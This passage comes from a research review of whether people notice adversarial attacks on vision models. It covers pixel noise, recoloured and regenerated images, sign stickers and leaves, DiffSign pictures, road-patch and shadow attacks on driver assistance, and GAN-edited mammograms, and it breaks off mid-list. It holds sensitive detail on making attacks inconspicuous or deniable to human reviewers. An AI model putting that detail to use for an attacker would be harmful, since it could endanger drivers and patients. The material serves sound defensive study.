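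The 2017 description therefore seems plausible for someone who glances at a still picture, but less so for a reviewer who knows what the noise looks like. To be fairly safe from such a reviewer, an attacker would have to use ε = 2 or less. That would greatly weaken the universal pattern, but an attack fitted to each photograph can succeed even at ε = 1.

### Invisibility inferred from image metrics

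Testing people takes time and money, so many researchers calculate how similar the altered picture is to the original and infer from the score whether people would notice. Three scores are common:

- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the average squared change to the pixels. Higher values mean smaller changes.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. It is 1 for identical pictures.
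- Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two pictures. It is 0 for identical pictures.

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, lists all three as measures of imperceptibility and notes that researchers sometimes test people as well. Sen and colleagues' results gave reason not to rely on SSIM to measure imperceptibility, but papers from 2026 still do.

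*SRAW-Attack* (2026), for example, presents an attack that slightly warps radar images. The attack had the highest SSIM and the lowest LPIPS of the methods compared, which the paper interprets as superior "perceptual invisibility". Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, use all three scores to measure how imperceptible their triggers are. The triggers are small shapes, such as semi-transparent circles, that can make a segmentation network relabel a car as road if the attacker has tampered with its training data. *Anti-I2V* (2026) relies mainly on SSIM and PSNR, though it acknowledges that they do not reflect human vision well.

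*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats LPIPS values above 0.5 as perceptible. Its own altered pictures, including some with noise at ε = 32, stayed below 0.29, which the paper describes as "well within the imperceptibility threshold".

*RAID* (2025), a collection of altered pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports an average LPIPS of 0.09 at ε = 8, 0.24 at ε = 16 and 0.40 at ε = 32. Under a cut-off of 0.5, even the average at ε = 32 would count as imperceptible. But Elsayed and colleagues chose ε = 32 for their experiment because it was large enough for people to notice on a computer screen.

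The scores can also rank changes differently from how people do. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), noise at ε = 8 had an average LPIPS of 0.067 and was perceptible on close inspection in a minority of pictures. Cropping a picture by two pixels and resizing it gave a slightly worse score, 0.074, though hardly anyone would notice the change. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports the reverse problem, that JPEG compression had low LPIPS values despite leaving significant artefacts. The paper still uses LPIPS and SSIM to describe one version of its attack as reasonably imperceptible.

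The scores are still useful for comparing attacks, and they can reveal differences that are not visible from ε alone. On street scenes from Cityscapes, *VeilLens* (2026) found that one method had 7.7 times the LPIPS of another at the same ε of 8. The first had altered 99% of the pixels and the second 61%. The researchers would still need to ask reviewers whether they notice either change. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) and *RAID* treat a lower score as evidence of less measured distortion, and neither infers from it that people would miss the change.

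### Noise that sways people's own judgement

A comparison check depends on the reviewer recognising what is in the photograph. If adversarial noise also misled people, the reviewer might make the same mistake as the network and see no conflict between the photograph and its segmentation map.

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether such noise can mislead people who have very little time. They showed 38 participants each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then flickering black-and-white patterns. Participants then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The researchers had computed the noise, at ε = 32, to fool ten networks at once. They had first blurred the networks' input roughly as the human eye does, so that the attack could not depend on details people wouldn't see.

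The noise reduced people's accuracy. In the test with cats and dogs, 29 of 35 participants did worse on the adversarial pictures than on clean ones. To check whether the noise was simply making the pictures harder to see, the researchers also added it upside down. The flipped noise was just as strong but fooled the networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. Of the 35 participants, 22 did worse on the adversarial pictures than on those with flipped noise.

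In another test, neither answer was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane with noise that pushed networks towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the answer favoured by the noise more than half the time.

These effects largely depended on the short exposure. Elsayed and colleagues found that people with unlimited time generally still recognised the animal. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, later repeated the task with cats and dogs without a time limit. People misidentified 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of those with flipped noise. The researchers think noise this strong may partly hide the features that distinguish the animals.

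Veerabadran and colleagues then tried fainter noise, from ε = 2 to ε = 16, and let people look for as long as they liked. In the most convincing version, they made two altered copies of one photograph, for example an omelette with one copy pushed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They asked about 390 people which copy looked more like a cat, and in other trials which looked more like a truck. Asking both questions helped them check whether people simply preferred the clearer copy, because people who did would choose the same copy for both questions.

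At ε = 2, people chose the copy that matched the question 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A neural network that the researchers had not used to create the noise did so 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with ε. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) add in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

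Brain recordings also suggest that very faint noise can have an effect. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, computed noise to alter the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. They succeeded with a total change smaller than turning one black pixel white. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this would change each colour value by less than one step. When 50 people briefly saw the clean and altered pictures one after the other, they judged correctly whether the two were identical 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

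This influence seems to pose little practical danger to someone checking a segmentation. Participants chose between two nearly identical pictures, and neither answer contradicted what they could plainly see. In a separate test with single pictures, people made relatively few mistakes about the object even at ε = 16. So a reviewer with a few seconds to look should still recognise the three pedestrians on the crossing, whether or not she sees the noise, though someone who gets only a brief glimpse of each frame has less protection.

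A reviewer might also try to guess from the picture what the network has mistaken it for. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate the labels machines give to adversarial images, and suggests that people might help defend against attacks. However, its images included ones resembling television static and collages of features, which are much odder than a photograph with faint noise. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely between participants and images. Agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Checking the network's output is a better way for a reviewer to find out what it has got wrong.

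## Recoloured and regenerated images rated by 346 people

Most of the attacks in the previous section kept every pixel value within a few steps of the original. Researchers chose that limit, and an attacker can ignore it. For example, they might turn a blue sofa green, or have an image generator redraw the whole picture with slightly different details. The results are called unrestricted adversarial examples.

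Defences against small noise give attackers a reason to make larger changes that still look natural. Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to changes of about the size used in training, and certified defences prove that no change below a set size can alter the model's answer. Neither guarantees protection against larger changes. Lowering a sofa's red value from 180 to 60 is a change of 120 steps, far beyond any such limit, but the sofa may still look ordinary. Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Real Is Real?* that some attacks recolour only things like furniture, which look natural in many colours.

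For the same reason, ε no longer shows whether people will notice the change. A change of 120 steps may go unnoticed on a sofa but look absurd on a banana, so researchers have to ask viewers. Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues found that few papers on unrestricted attacks had done so, and that none had produced statistically sound results.

### Who rated what

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues built the SCOOTER framework to fill this gap and used it to test six attacks, each on a separate group of online participants. Participants first took a colour vision test, because a colour-blind person could overlook recolouring. They then read a description of typical modifications, such as filters, odd colours, stray pixels and unnaturally sharp edges. To pass a comprehension check, they had to pick the modified image in at least five of six pairs.

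In the main part, each person rated 106 single images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with 0 for unsure. These were 50 unaltered photographs, 50 images from the attack under test, and six attention checks. Three of the checks were badly distorted images, and the other three had text across the picture telling participants which answer to choose. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more checks. On average, people took about seven seconds per image.

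Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 provided usable ratings. Seventeen failed the colour test, 16 the comprehension check and five the attention checks, and the rest dropped out or had technical problems.

This screening could make people look more perceptive than they are, because the comprehension check removes those who are bad at the task being studied. For one of the colour attacks, the researchers added back seven people who had got only four of the six pairs right, and the mean rating of altered images changed only from −1.67 to −1.65. But that attack was among the easiest to spot, and the screening may matter more for subtler ones.

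All six attacks targeted a ResNet50 that had been adversarially trained so that faint noise would not be enough to fool it. Three of them recolour the photograph. SemanticAdv shifts its hue and saturation but keeps its brightness, cAdv feeds misleading hints to a program that colours in pictures, and NCF gives each region colours common to similar regions in other photographs. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. These attacks steer this process towards a picture that resembles the original but that the ResNet50 misclassifies.

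### Showing that two sets of images look alike

A small study can easily miss a difference between the mean ratings of real and altered images, so finding no statistically significant difference doesn't show that people can't tell them apart. Suppose altered images score 0.3 points lower than real ones, with a standard error of 0.3. The 90% confidence interval for the true gap then runs from about −0.2 to 0.8. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes gaps large enough to mean that people often see the change.

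An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher sets a margin in advance, here 0.2 points, and has to show that the gap lies within it. If Δ is the mean rating of real images minus the mean rating of altered ones, the data must rule out two possibilities:

- Δ < −0.2: altered images look more real than real ones, by more than the margin.
- Δ > 0.2: altered images look less real than real ones, by more than the margin.

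An attack passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −0.2 and 0.2. This is the same as rejecting, at the 5% level, both the hypothesis that the gap is −0.2 or lower and the hypothesis that it is 0.2 or higher. In a larger study, an attack with a gap of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.05 would pass, because its interval would run from −0.03 to 0.13.

Fazlija and colleagues based the margin on how much ratings vary by chance. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and calculated each group's mean rating of the real photographs. In the SemanticAdv experiment, the group means ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, around an overall mean of 0.92, so the choice of participants alone could shift the result by almost 0.2. The simulations also suggested that 50 people per attack were enough, far fewer than the 690 in the 2024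 plan. Because the margin reflects sampling error, an operator can't use it to judge how large a difference would matter in practice.

For SemanticAdv, the real photographs had a mean rating of 0.921 and the altered ones −1.063:

Δ = 0.921 − (−1.063) = 1.984

This is almost ten times the margin. The data easily ruled out the first possibility but not the second, which had a p-value of 1.000 when ruling it out required a value below 0.05.

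Failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove that images look different, but the p-value here does. It is so close to 1 that a one-sided test in the opposite direction, on the same data, would overwhelmingly reject the claim that the gap is smaller than 0.2.

### None of the six attacks passed

The table lists the attacks from most to least obvious. The third column gives the share of photographs for which the attack fooled the network. Participants saw an altered image only if it had fooled the network.

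| Attack | Typical traces | Fooled the network | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | strong colours across the picture | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| cAdv | patches of odd colour | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| DiffAttack | overly smooth textures, garbled text | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| SemanticAdv | greyish tints | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| ACA | a new picture that only vaguely resembles the original | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
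| AdvPP | sharpened edges, warped background | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |

Even AdvPP, the most convincing attack, had a gap more than five times the margin. In a seventh experiment, the researchers tried an attack designed to work on networks it has no access to. Its gap was slightly smaller, at 1.01, but only 108 of the 2,966 images fooled the network.

Newer methods were not always harder to spot. SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six, had a smaller gap than DiffAttack, which uses a modern image generator.

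In the experiments with the subtler attacks, AdvPP and ACA, participants also rated unaltered photographs lower than in the other four experiments and spent over eight seconds on each image instead of about six. These attacks apparently made people doubt ordinary photographs, which would mean more false alarms for an operator.

Automated measures of image quality matched human ratings no better for these images than for pixel noise. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of the measures into one ranking, NCF came first and AdvPP and ACA came last, almost the reverse of the ranking from human ratings.

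### What a mean rating can hide

A mean of −0.52 does not imply that people caught most of the AdvPP images. The mean would be −0.52 if they had rated 52 out of 100 altered images −1 and the others 0, without being sure about any of them. It would also be −0.52 if they had rated 63 images −2 and 37 images +2, judging more than a third to be definitely real.

The means do set a minimum for the hit rate, though. No rating can be lower than −2, so the share of altered images rated below zero must be at least half the size of the negative mean. This minimum is 84% for NCF and cAdv and 53% for SemanticAdv, but only 26% for AdvPP. The true hit rates were probably higher, since any altered images rated as real must be offset by more low ratings elsewhere. The false alarm rate is even less certain, because a mean of 0.59 for real photographs is possible with any rate between 0% and 47%.

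As in the bird survey, the task was easier than real inspection. Participants had signed up for a study called "How good are you at detecting modified images?", they had turned their screens to full brightness, and half of the images they rated came from an attack.

In practice, a reviewer would also see messier unaltered images than the study's participants did. Fazlija and colleagues had removed photographs with watermarks, coloured borders, filters or odd tints, and had to crop or replace pictures in more than half of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They also told participants to count any filter as a modification. Many incoming images may have harmless edits like these, so a reviewer who correctly notices that a picture has been recoloured still doesn't know whether anyone meant to mislead the model.

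The choice of network may, however, have made the altered images look less natural than necessary. Recoloured images in the original papers looked more natural, and Fazlija and colleagues suggest this is partly because their robust network required larger changes. An attacker facing an ordinary network might need only a milder tint. An attacker can also try many photographs and use only the most convincing result, which an average over all of them doesn't reflect.

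### GPT-4o as a first screen

Testing one attack on people cost about £215, so Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI vision-language model (one that processes both images and text). They gave it instructions based on the participants' instructions and had it rate every image separately on the same scale. Rating nearly 3,000 images this way would cost about $5.

| Images | Rated as modified by GPT-4o | Mean rating, GPT-4o | Mean rating, people |
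|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 95% | −1.50 | −1.69 |
| cAdv | 90% | −1.41 | −1.67 |
| SemanticAdv | 89% | −0.91 | −1.06 |
| DiffAttack | 89% | −1.51 | −1.39 |
| ACA | 61% | −0.63 | −1.16 |
| AdvPP | 29% | 0.50 | −0.52 |
| Real photographs | at most 4% | 1.81 | 0.87 |

GPT-4o reliably flagged images from four of the six attacks, but missed many from ACA and most from AdvPP, the two with the smallest gaps in the human ratings. A researcher could save some money by asking the model whether a new attack is obvious before asking people, though people may still see changes that the model misses.

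GPT-4o distinguished AdvPP images from real photographs to some extent, but it rated both highly, which makes its result for AdvPP look worse than it is. On average, it rated the real photographs 1.31 points higher, a wider gap than the 1.11 points in the human ratings. An operator could recheck images with middling ratings, but this would cause more false alarms.

If 10 of 10,000 images were altered, as in the earlier estimate for segmentation maps, and GPT-4o flagged 90% of the altered ones, it would find nine and also flag up to 420 clean images. A person could recheck the flagged images, at most 429, far more easily than all 10,000, provided that GPT-4o can detect the attack.

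### Newer models as screeners

GPT-4o is now several generations old. Nobody seems to have published a test of a newer model on the SCOOTER images, but researchers have tested several newer models on AI-generated faces and edited photographs. Those images are meant to deceive people rather than a classifier, so the results apply only loosely to adversarial examples.

Newer models seem better at judging faces. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), GPT-5.2 identified AI-generated faces with a mean accuracy of 78.8%, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 3, though the models often failed to point out structural flaws in the images. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared 19 models with people on the same portraits, and the strongest models did better than the young adults. But some models favoured one answer more heavily than any person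 did, and their stated confidence was little guide to whether they were right. The flaws they described tended to fit their verdict even when it was wrong, so a reviewer should be wary of a model's explanation for flagging an image, even if it sounds plausible.

Hard cases still defeat most general models. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, assembled 79 fake and 21 real images, mostly small and heavily compressed. The fakes included face swaps, stills from AI-generated video and photographs with one AI-edited area. Seven vision-language models judged them without special training:

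| Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini | 52% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 0% |
| Qwen | 34% | 5% |
| Nemotron | 23% | 5% |
| GPT | 23% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 had the highest plain accuracy of the seven models, at 71%, but it flagged every real photograph, so it was useless for screening. The other models flagged images sparingly and missed about half of the fakes or more. With only 21 real images, one false alarm adds about five percentage points to the false-alarm rate, so small differences in the last column mean little.

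Some of the misses again depend on the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 had an area under the curve of 79, compared with 70 for Gemini, but it caught fewer fakes because fewer of its scores crossed the fixed threshold of 50%. An operator who set the threshold using some known examples might do better with Claude.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use the model to measure how well an image matches each of a fixed set of text descriptions, rather than asking it for a verdict. They then train a small classifier to recognise unusual patterns in those matches. The classifier also worked fairly well on attacks absent from its training. They tested it mainly on pixel noise, so it is unclear how well the method would detect recoloured or regenerated pictures.

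Image editors that follow written instructions produce changes that are harder to detect. In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested general vision-language models on authentic photographs and on ones that Google's Nano-Banana had altered, for example by removing a sign or making a man look older. The best model, the fairly small Qwen3-VL-8B, flagged 52% of the edited images and 44% of the authentic ones, barely better than guessing. They did not test the largest commercial models.

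Specialised detectors did far better after training on Nano-Banana's edits, with areas under the curve of nearly 99 or higher. Their scores fell to between 41 and 70 on a different editor's edits of the same photographs. To find out what the detectors had learned, Nguyen and colleagues restored the original pixels in edited images wherever the edit was visible. The detectors they tested this way still separated most of these images from real photographs, more easily than when only the edited patch was pasted into an untouched photograph. These detectors were mainly responding to a faint trace that the editor leaves across the whole picture.

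A detector like this might catch images from attacks such as ACA, which regenerate the whole picture, even when a person would accept them. It would probably also flag photographs harmlessly retouched with the same generator, and an attacker could evade it by switching to a different generator.

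## Patches and altered traffic signs that people see but do not suspect

A recoloured sofa can pass as ordinary because sofas come in many colours. Some attackers similarly make visible changes that have an ordinary explanation. Many traffic signs have a sticker, a stain or a wet leaf on them, and a driver who notices one will probably blame vandals or the weather rather than suspect that someone put it there to mislead a camera. Such an attack can succeed even if everybody sees the change, as long as nobody finds it suspicious.

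Most of these alterations are adversarial patches, which are confined to one area of an object or image. The attacker can usually change that area by any amount, so ε is as poor a guide here as it was for recoloured pictures.

### From eyeglass frames to fallen leaves

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues used patterned eyeglass frames to make face recognition software mistake the wearer for someone else. They called such attacks inconspicuous, a word Metzen and colleagues later applied to segmentation. The frames were in full view, but observers might not suspect them because some people wear unusual glasses.

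According to *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017, and later researchers tried to make patches less suspicious, for example by disguising them as QR codes. Traffic signs soon became a popular target. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) credits Eykholt and colleagues with the best-known early attack, which used black and white stickers on the face of a sign. *Rogue Signs* (2018) made a recognition system classify logos and invented signs as traffic signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was the first to fool a commercial car's sign reader, using changes adapted to speed limit signs so that people would be less likely to notice them.

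Later attacks have used other alterations that have an innocent explanation. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) pasted pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves onto photographs of five signs. With each leaf placed where it did the most damage, the classifier misread 10 of the 15 combinations of leaf and sign. It mistook a merge sign for a pedestrian crossing with about 97% confidence, whichever leaf was on it. Etim and Szefer describe the changes as "nearly imperceptible to human observers", which can't be right for leaves that cover a tenth of the sign or more. They argue more convincingly that the attack has plausible deniability, because a leaf on a sign could have come from a nearby tree.

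Ji and colleagues instead put the alteration around the rim of the sign, because drivers look at the number or arrow in the middle. They capped the colour difference between the rim and its surroundings at 12, on a scale where they class differences of 10 or more as clearly noticeable. A person standing in front of the sign could therefore probably see the altered rim. Ji and colleagues measured its stealth with similarity scores such as SSIM, and neither they nor Etim and Szefer report a test with viewers.

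### What 121 people made of the DiffSign images

An attacker can also leave the real signs alone and put up a picture that machines, but not people, recognise as a sign. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that look like advertising or street art, some with a ghost or a panda. Their method, DiffSign, steers the generator until a recognition system classifies the picture as, for example, a stop sign. A car using such a system may then brake hard in moving traffic.

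Ma and colleagues tested the pictures on two production cars, using a 5 km/h speed limit and a children-crossing warning as the false signs. The cars displayed the false sign on 97% of passes.

They also recruited 121 people to judge images from DiffSign and from earlier attacks. The first question was "Do you think there is a real [Sign Type] in this image?" A low figure on this question favours the attacker, because the attack depends on people seeing no sign where the machine detects one. The second question was "Do you think this image is likely to appear in daily life?" The last column of the table gives the average share of images in which eight object detectors, tested separately, detected a stop sign.

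| Image | People who saw a real sign | People who thought it likely in daily life | Detectors that saw a stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 90% | – | – |
| FTE (pixel pattern) | – | 14% | – |
| SIB (pixel pattern) | 21% | 12% | 17% |
| NDD (image generator), without the word "STOP" | 26% | 18% | 15% |
| NDD, with the word "STOP" | 68% | 63% | 46% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% | 83% |

Among the earlier attacks, only NDD with the word "STOP" looked ordinary to most people, probably because most people took it for a stop sign. Among the attacks that people rarely mistook for signs, DiffSign images looked ordinary most often, but 59% of participants did not think them likely to appear in daily life.

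Ma and colleagues deliberately did not ask participants whether the images made them suspicious, because asking whether an image looks malicious prompts people to look for malice. That precaution is sensible, but it makes the 41% hard to interpret. Someone may think a panda in a red octagon is unlikely to appear in daily life and still take it for art. The paper also does not report how many people thought an ordinary sign or real street art was likely to appear in daily life. If only 60% would say so of real street art, 41% is a good result for the attacker, but if 95% would, DiffSign's images still look rather strange.

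A further test with 100 people helps explain why the attack works. Ma and colleagues generated stop signs with one feature missing and compared how often people and a recognition system still saw a stop sign:

| Feature removed | People | Recognition system |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All of these | 16% | 54% |

People relied more on the word than on any other single feature, while the system relied most on the shape. An attacker can therefore remove the word and keep the features that the system uses.

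Ma and colleagues suggest training recognition systems to rely more on text. An attacker would then have to include legible text, so people would see the same false sign that the system detects, but they wouldn't necessarily be suspicious of it. The NDD images with the word "STOP" looked ordinary to 63% of people, and a driver may well accept a plausible stop sign in the wrong place.

For now, a driver has a chance to detect the attack by comparing the car's display with the road signs. The cars in the test showed the false speed limit on the dashboard or central screen, so a driver could notice a limit of 5 km/h with no such sign in sight. An experimenter in the back seat watched the display during the test, so the result doesn't show how often a driver would look at it.

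### Reading the figure of 4.2%

DiffSign hides the purpose of a visible picture, whereas IAP, described in the section on pixel noise, is meant to hide the change itself. People found IAP's patches only 4.2% of the time, against 94.5% for a standard patch attack. Both attacks altered a square that covered 14% of the image. The standard attack could change any value in the square by up to 16 steps. IAP had no such limit, but it kept the basic colour of each pixel and made its largest changes where the image was already busy.

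Each participant saw 20 pairs of pictures, ten for each attack, and each pair had one clean and one altered picture. They could answer that the left picture was adversarial, the right one was, both looked clean, or both looked adversarial. All 28 participants had a machine-learning background, and 82% already knew about adversarial examples.

These conditions should have made the patches easier to find, so the 94.5% is probably much too high for everyday viewing. The 4.2% is more impressive, because people hardly ever found the patch even when they knew what to look for and had the original beside it.

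However, the 4.2% looks lower than it would in many other tests because participants who saw no difference could answer that both pictures looked clean, which was always wrong. Someone who gave that answer every time would have scored 0%. If all the incorrect answers were of this kind and the participants had been made to guess left or right instead, they would have scored about 52%, close to chance. Either score would mean that people could barely see the patches.

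The obvious patches in half of the pairs may also have misled participants about what altered pictures look like, making the subtler ones seem clean by comparison. However, a few participants said that both pictures in an IAP pair looked adversarial, which the paper attributes to suspicion building up over repeated comparisons. Because the study included no pairs of two clean pictures, there is no way to tell how often this suspicion would have led to false alarms.

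With 28 people and ten pairs each, 4.2% is about 12 correct answers out of 280. A few observant participants or one badly hidden patch could account for most of them, so the exact figure could easily differ in another group. The gap between the two attacks is far too large to explain this way.

The result also applies only to pictures on a screen. For a physical test, the researchers printed patches that started from the image of a sticker, and these fooled the model 70% of the time on average. The printed patches are visible, and participants never judged them, so the 4.2% does not show that people would overlook a patch on a real object.

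### Do attackers need to hide anything?

Researchers have turned to stickers, which fits Gilmer and colleagues' argument that the research field imposed the limit on visibility and that most attackers have no such limit. They also argue that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could cover it with a bag or take it down. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since storms and accidents remove them too.

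Making an alteration inconspicuous can also weaken the attack. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) printed altered stop signs, moved a camera towards them and tested six classifiers on the videos. The visible alterations fooled the classifiers more often than the inconspicuous ones.

The main reply is that some attackers do have to care about being noticed, because people who notice can intervene. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) points out that a driver who sees an obvious attack on a driver-assistance system can take the wheel. Ji and colleagues add that a patch must be on a sign before the victim arrives, often for a long time, and that people usually notice a covered sign before long. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) similarly notes that a patch on clothing may lead other people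 to remark on the strange T-shirt.

These replies show that an attacker may need to avoid suspicion, which is a weaker requirement than invisibility. A bag over a stop sign fails because anyone can see that the sign is out of use, and somebody will report it or remove the bag. People can still read a sign with a sticker in the corner, so they have little reason to act. Gilmer and colleagues are therefore right that small pixel changes are a poor model of most attacks on signs, but the attacker still has to consider how the altered sign looks to people.

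How much an attacker needs to worry about suspicion depends on how long people have to notice the alteration. A driver must recognise the danger within seconds, whereas a road crew may have weeks to find a sticker. A leaf on the sign gives the attacker plausible deniability even after someone finds it and learns of an accident, because that person still can't tell whether anybody put it there.

### Drivers

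The best evidence on changes that people see but do not suspect comes from road surfaces. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) presents a road patch with a grey, dirt-like pattern that misleads automated lane centering, which steers a car along its lane. In an online survey, 100 people with driving experience imagined that the system was steering. They saw the road ahead as it would look 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 second before the car left its lane, and said each time whether they would take over.

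The researchers told participants that the survey was about road surfaces, including patches and scratches, but didn't mention attacks. Participants must therefore have paid attention to the patch, and its pattern was dense and prominent at its strongest. Yet fewer than 25% would have taken over driving even one second before the car left its lane. Fewer than 20% would have done so 2.5 seconds before, which is about the time an average driver needs to react to a hazard.

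The survey also included a clean patch without the dirt pattern. At 2.5 and 3 seconds, the two fainter versions of the attack led to about as many takeovers as the clean patch, with all three rates below 15%. Most participants apparently saw a dirty repair and thought the car could handle it. The survey asked only about taking over, so some may have found the patch odd but not dangerous. The researchers also excluded anyone who would have taken over on the unaltered road, and more nervous drivers would probably have intervened more often in every condition.

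In the shadow study, participants watched videos of simulated drives and reported anything abnormal. The attack lets sunlight through gaps in a roadside object, casting bright stripes that resemble lane markings on the asphalt. On a clear day, participants reported the stripes in 20% of trials and raised an alert in 14% of trials without stripes. On a wet road, they reported the stripes in 15%. The clear-day rates are close enough to suggest that the stripes aroused little suspicion, but it is unclear how many people overlooked them and how many took them for ordinary sunlight.

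In the study's attack videos, the car travelled at only 8 to 10 km/h on a road with no traffic or pedestrians to distract the participants. At normal speeds, they would have had less time to notice the stripes.

Some visible patches do not seem harmless to drivers. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) tested patches against cruise control that adjusts a car's speed automatically. The fainter digital patches were nearly imperceptible to people with driving experience, but a physical patch had a takeover rate of 80%. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but drivers may find a dirty road repair easier to dismiss as harmless.

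No published study seems to have measured how often drivers notice or suspect an altered traffic sign at normal speed. Tests from moving cars have mostly measured how camera systems classify the signs. In *Rogue Signs*, for example, a car approached from about 24 metres at 16 km/h. Ma and colleagues tested their pictures from up to 30 metres away, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in about 2.2 seconds, during which the driver also has to watch the road.

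*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) used a similar viewing time. It showed 126 people each image for 2.5 seconds, recorded where they looked, and then asked them to rate how natural the image was. A study of traffic signs could use the same method, include signs with ordinary stickers and dirt among the altered ones, and ask people afterwards what they had noticed and what they thought had caused it.

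### Passers-by and road crews

Pedestrians have more time than drivers, and those who live nearby may notice that a sign has changed. *Dirty Road Can Attack* argues that its patch would not alarm them either, because they would see it from roughly 7 metres, about the same distance as the driver in the survey's last picture. But the survey asked whether people would take over the steering, and their answers are a poor guide to whether a pedestrian would report a strange patch of road. Pedestrians also don't see how the car's software has interpreted the scene, so they can do only an input check.

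Road crews have the best opportunity to remove an altered sign or road patch, and they can do so without suspecting an attack. A crew that routinely cleans off graffiti and wet leaves will also remove adversarial versions of them, even though their innocent appearance protects the attacker from blame. How long a sticker would last depends on how often crews inspect the sign and how much dirt they tolerate, and no study appears to have tested this with adversarial alterations.

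Routine cleaning of traffic signs would do little against a picture on a billboard or the back of a van. Other alterations are visible only at certain times, so a cleaning crew could miss them. The stripes of sunlight appear only when the sun is in the right position. *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a transparent ink that glows only under ultraviolet light, so without that light an inspector would see nothing unusual.

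## Radiologists looking for edited mammograms

An attacker who edits a medical image can change what the reader is looking for. A driver can still read a stop sign with a sticker on it, and will stop. But if software paints a tumour into an image of a healthy breast, a careful radiologist may see the same tumour that the diagnostic software detects. Comparing the image with the software's output then reveals nothing, because they agree and both are false, so the radiologist has to notice that the image itself is not genuine.

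For *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) collected 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and trained a model to classify each image as cancer or no cancer. They then edited images to reverse the model's answers and asked five breast radiologists to pick out the edited ones.

### Painting a cancer in or out

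The edits came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. "Adversarial" here refers to a contest between two networks during training, not to an attack. A generator produces pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Zhou and colleagues trained one generator to make cancerous mammograms look healthy and another to make healthy ones look cancerous. To remove a cancer, the generator minimised

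loss = −D(y′) + ‖y′ − y‖² / ‖y‖²

Here y is the original mammogram, y′ is the edited version, and D(y′) is the discriminator's score, which rises as y′ looks more like a real healthy mammogram. The second term grows with the difference between y and y′. The generator therefore learns to make the mammogram pass as healthy while changing it as little as possible.

The discriminator began as a copy of the diagnostic model, so the generator learned partly from the network it was later used to fool. An attacker without access to the model might do worse, though Zhou and colleagues point out that mammograms are widely available and that an attacker could train a similar generator on images from elsewhere.

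Before the attack, the model correctly classified 44 of 74 test images with cancer and 319 of 364 without. The edits reversed 42 of the 44 correct cancer diagnoses and 209 of the 319 correct negative results, or 69.1% of the correct answers overall. Many of the new classifications were in a sense correct for the edited image but wrong for the patient, as when the model classified an image as cancer-free after the edit had removed the visible cancer.

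### Five readers, before and after training

The radiologists did not have to diagnose anything. They labelled each image "real", "not real" or "unsure", and could take as long as they thought reasonable. They worked through five sessions:

- They looked at 100 mammograms that they knew were real, to get used to the reduced resolution.
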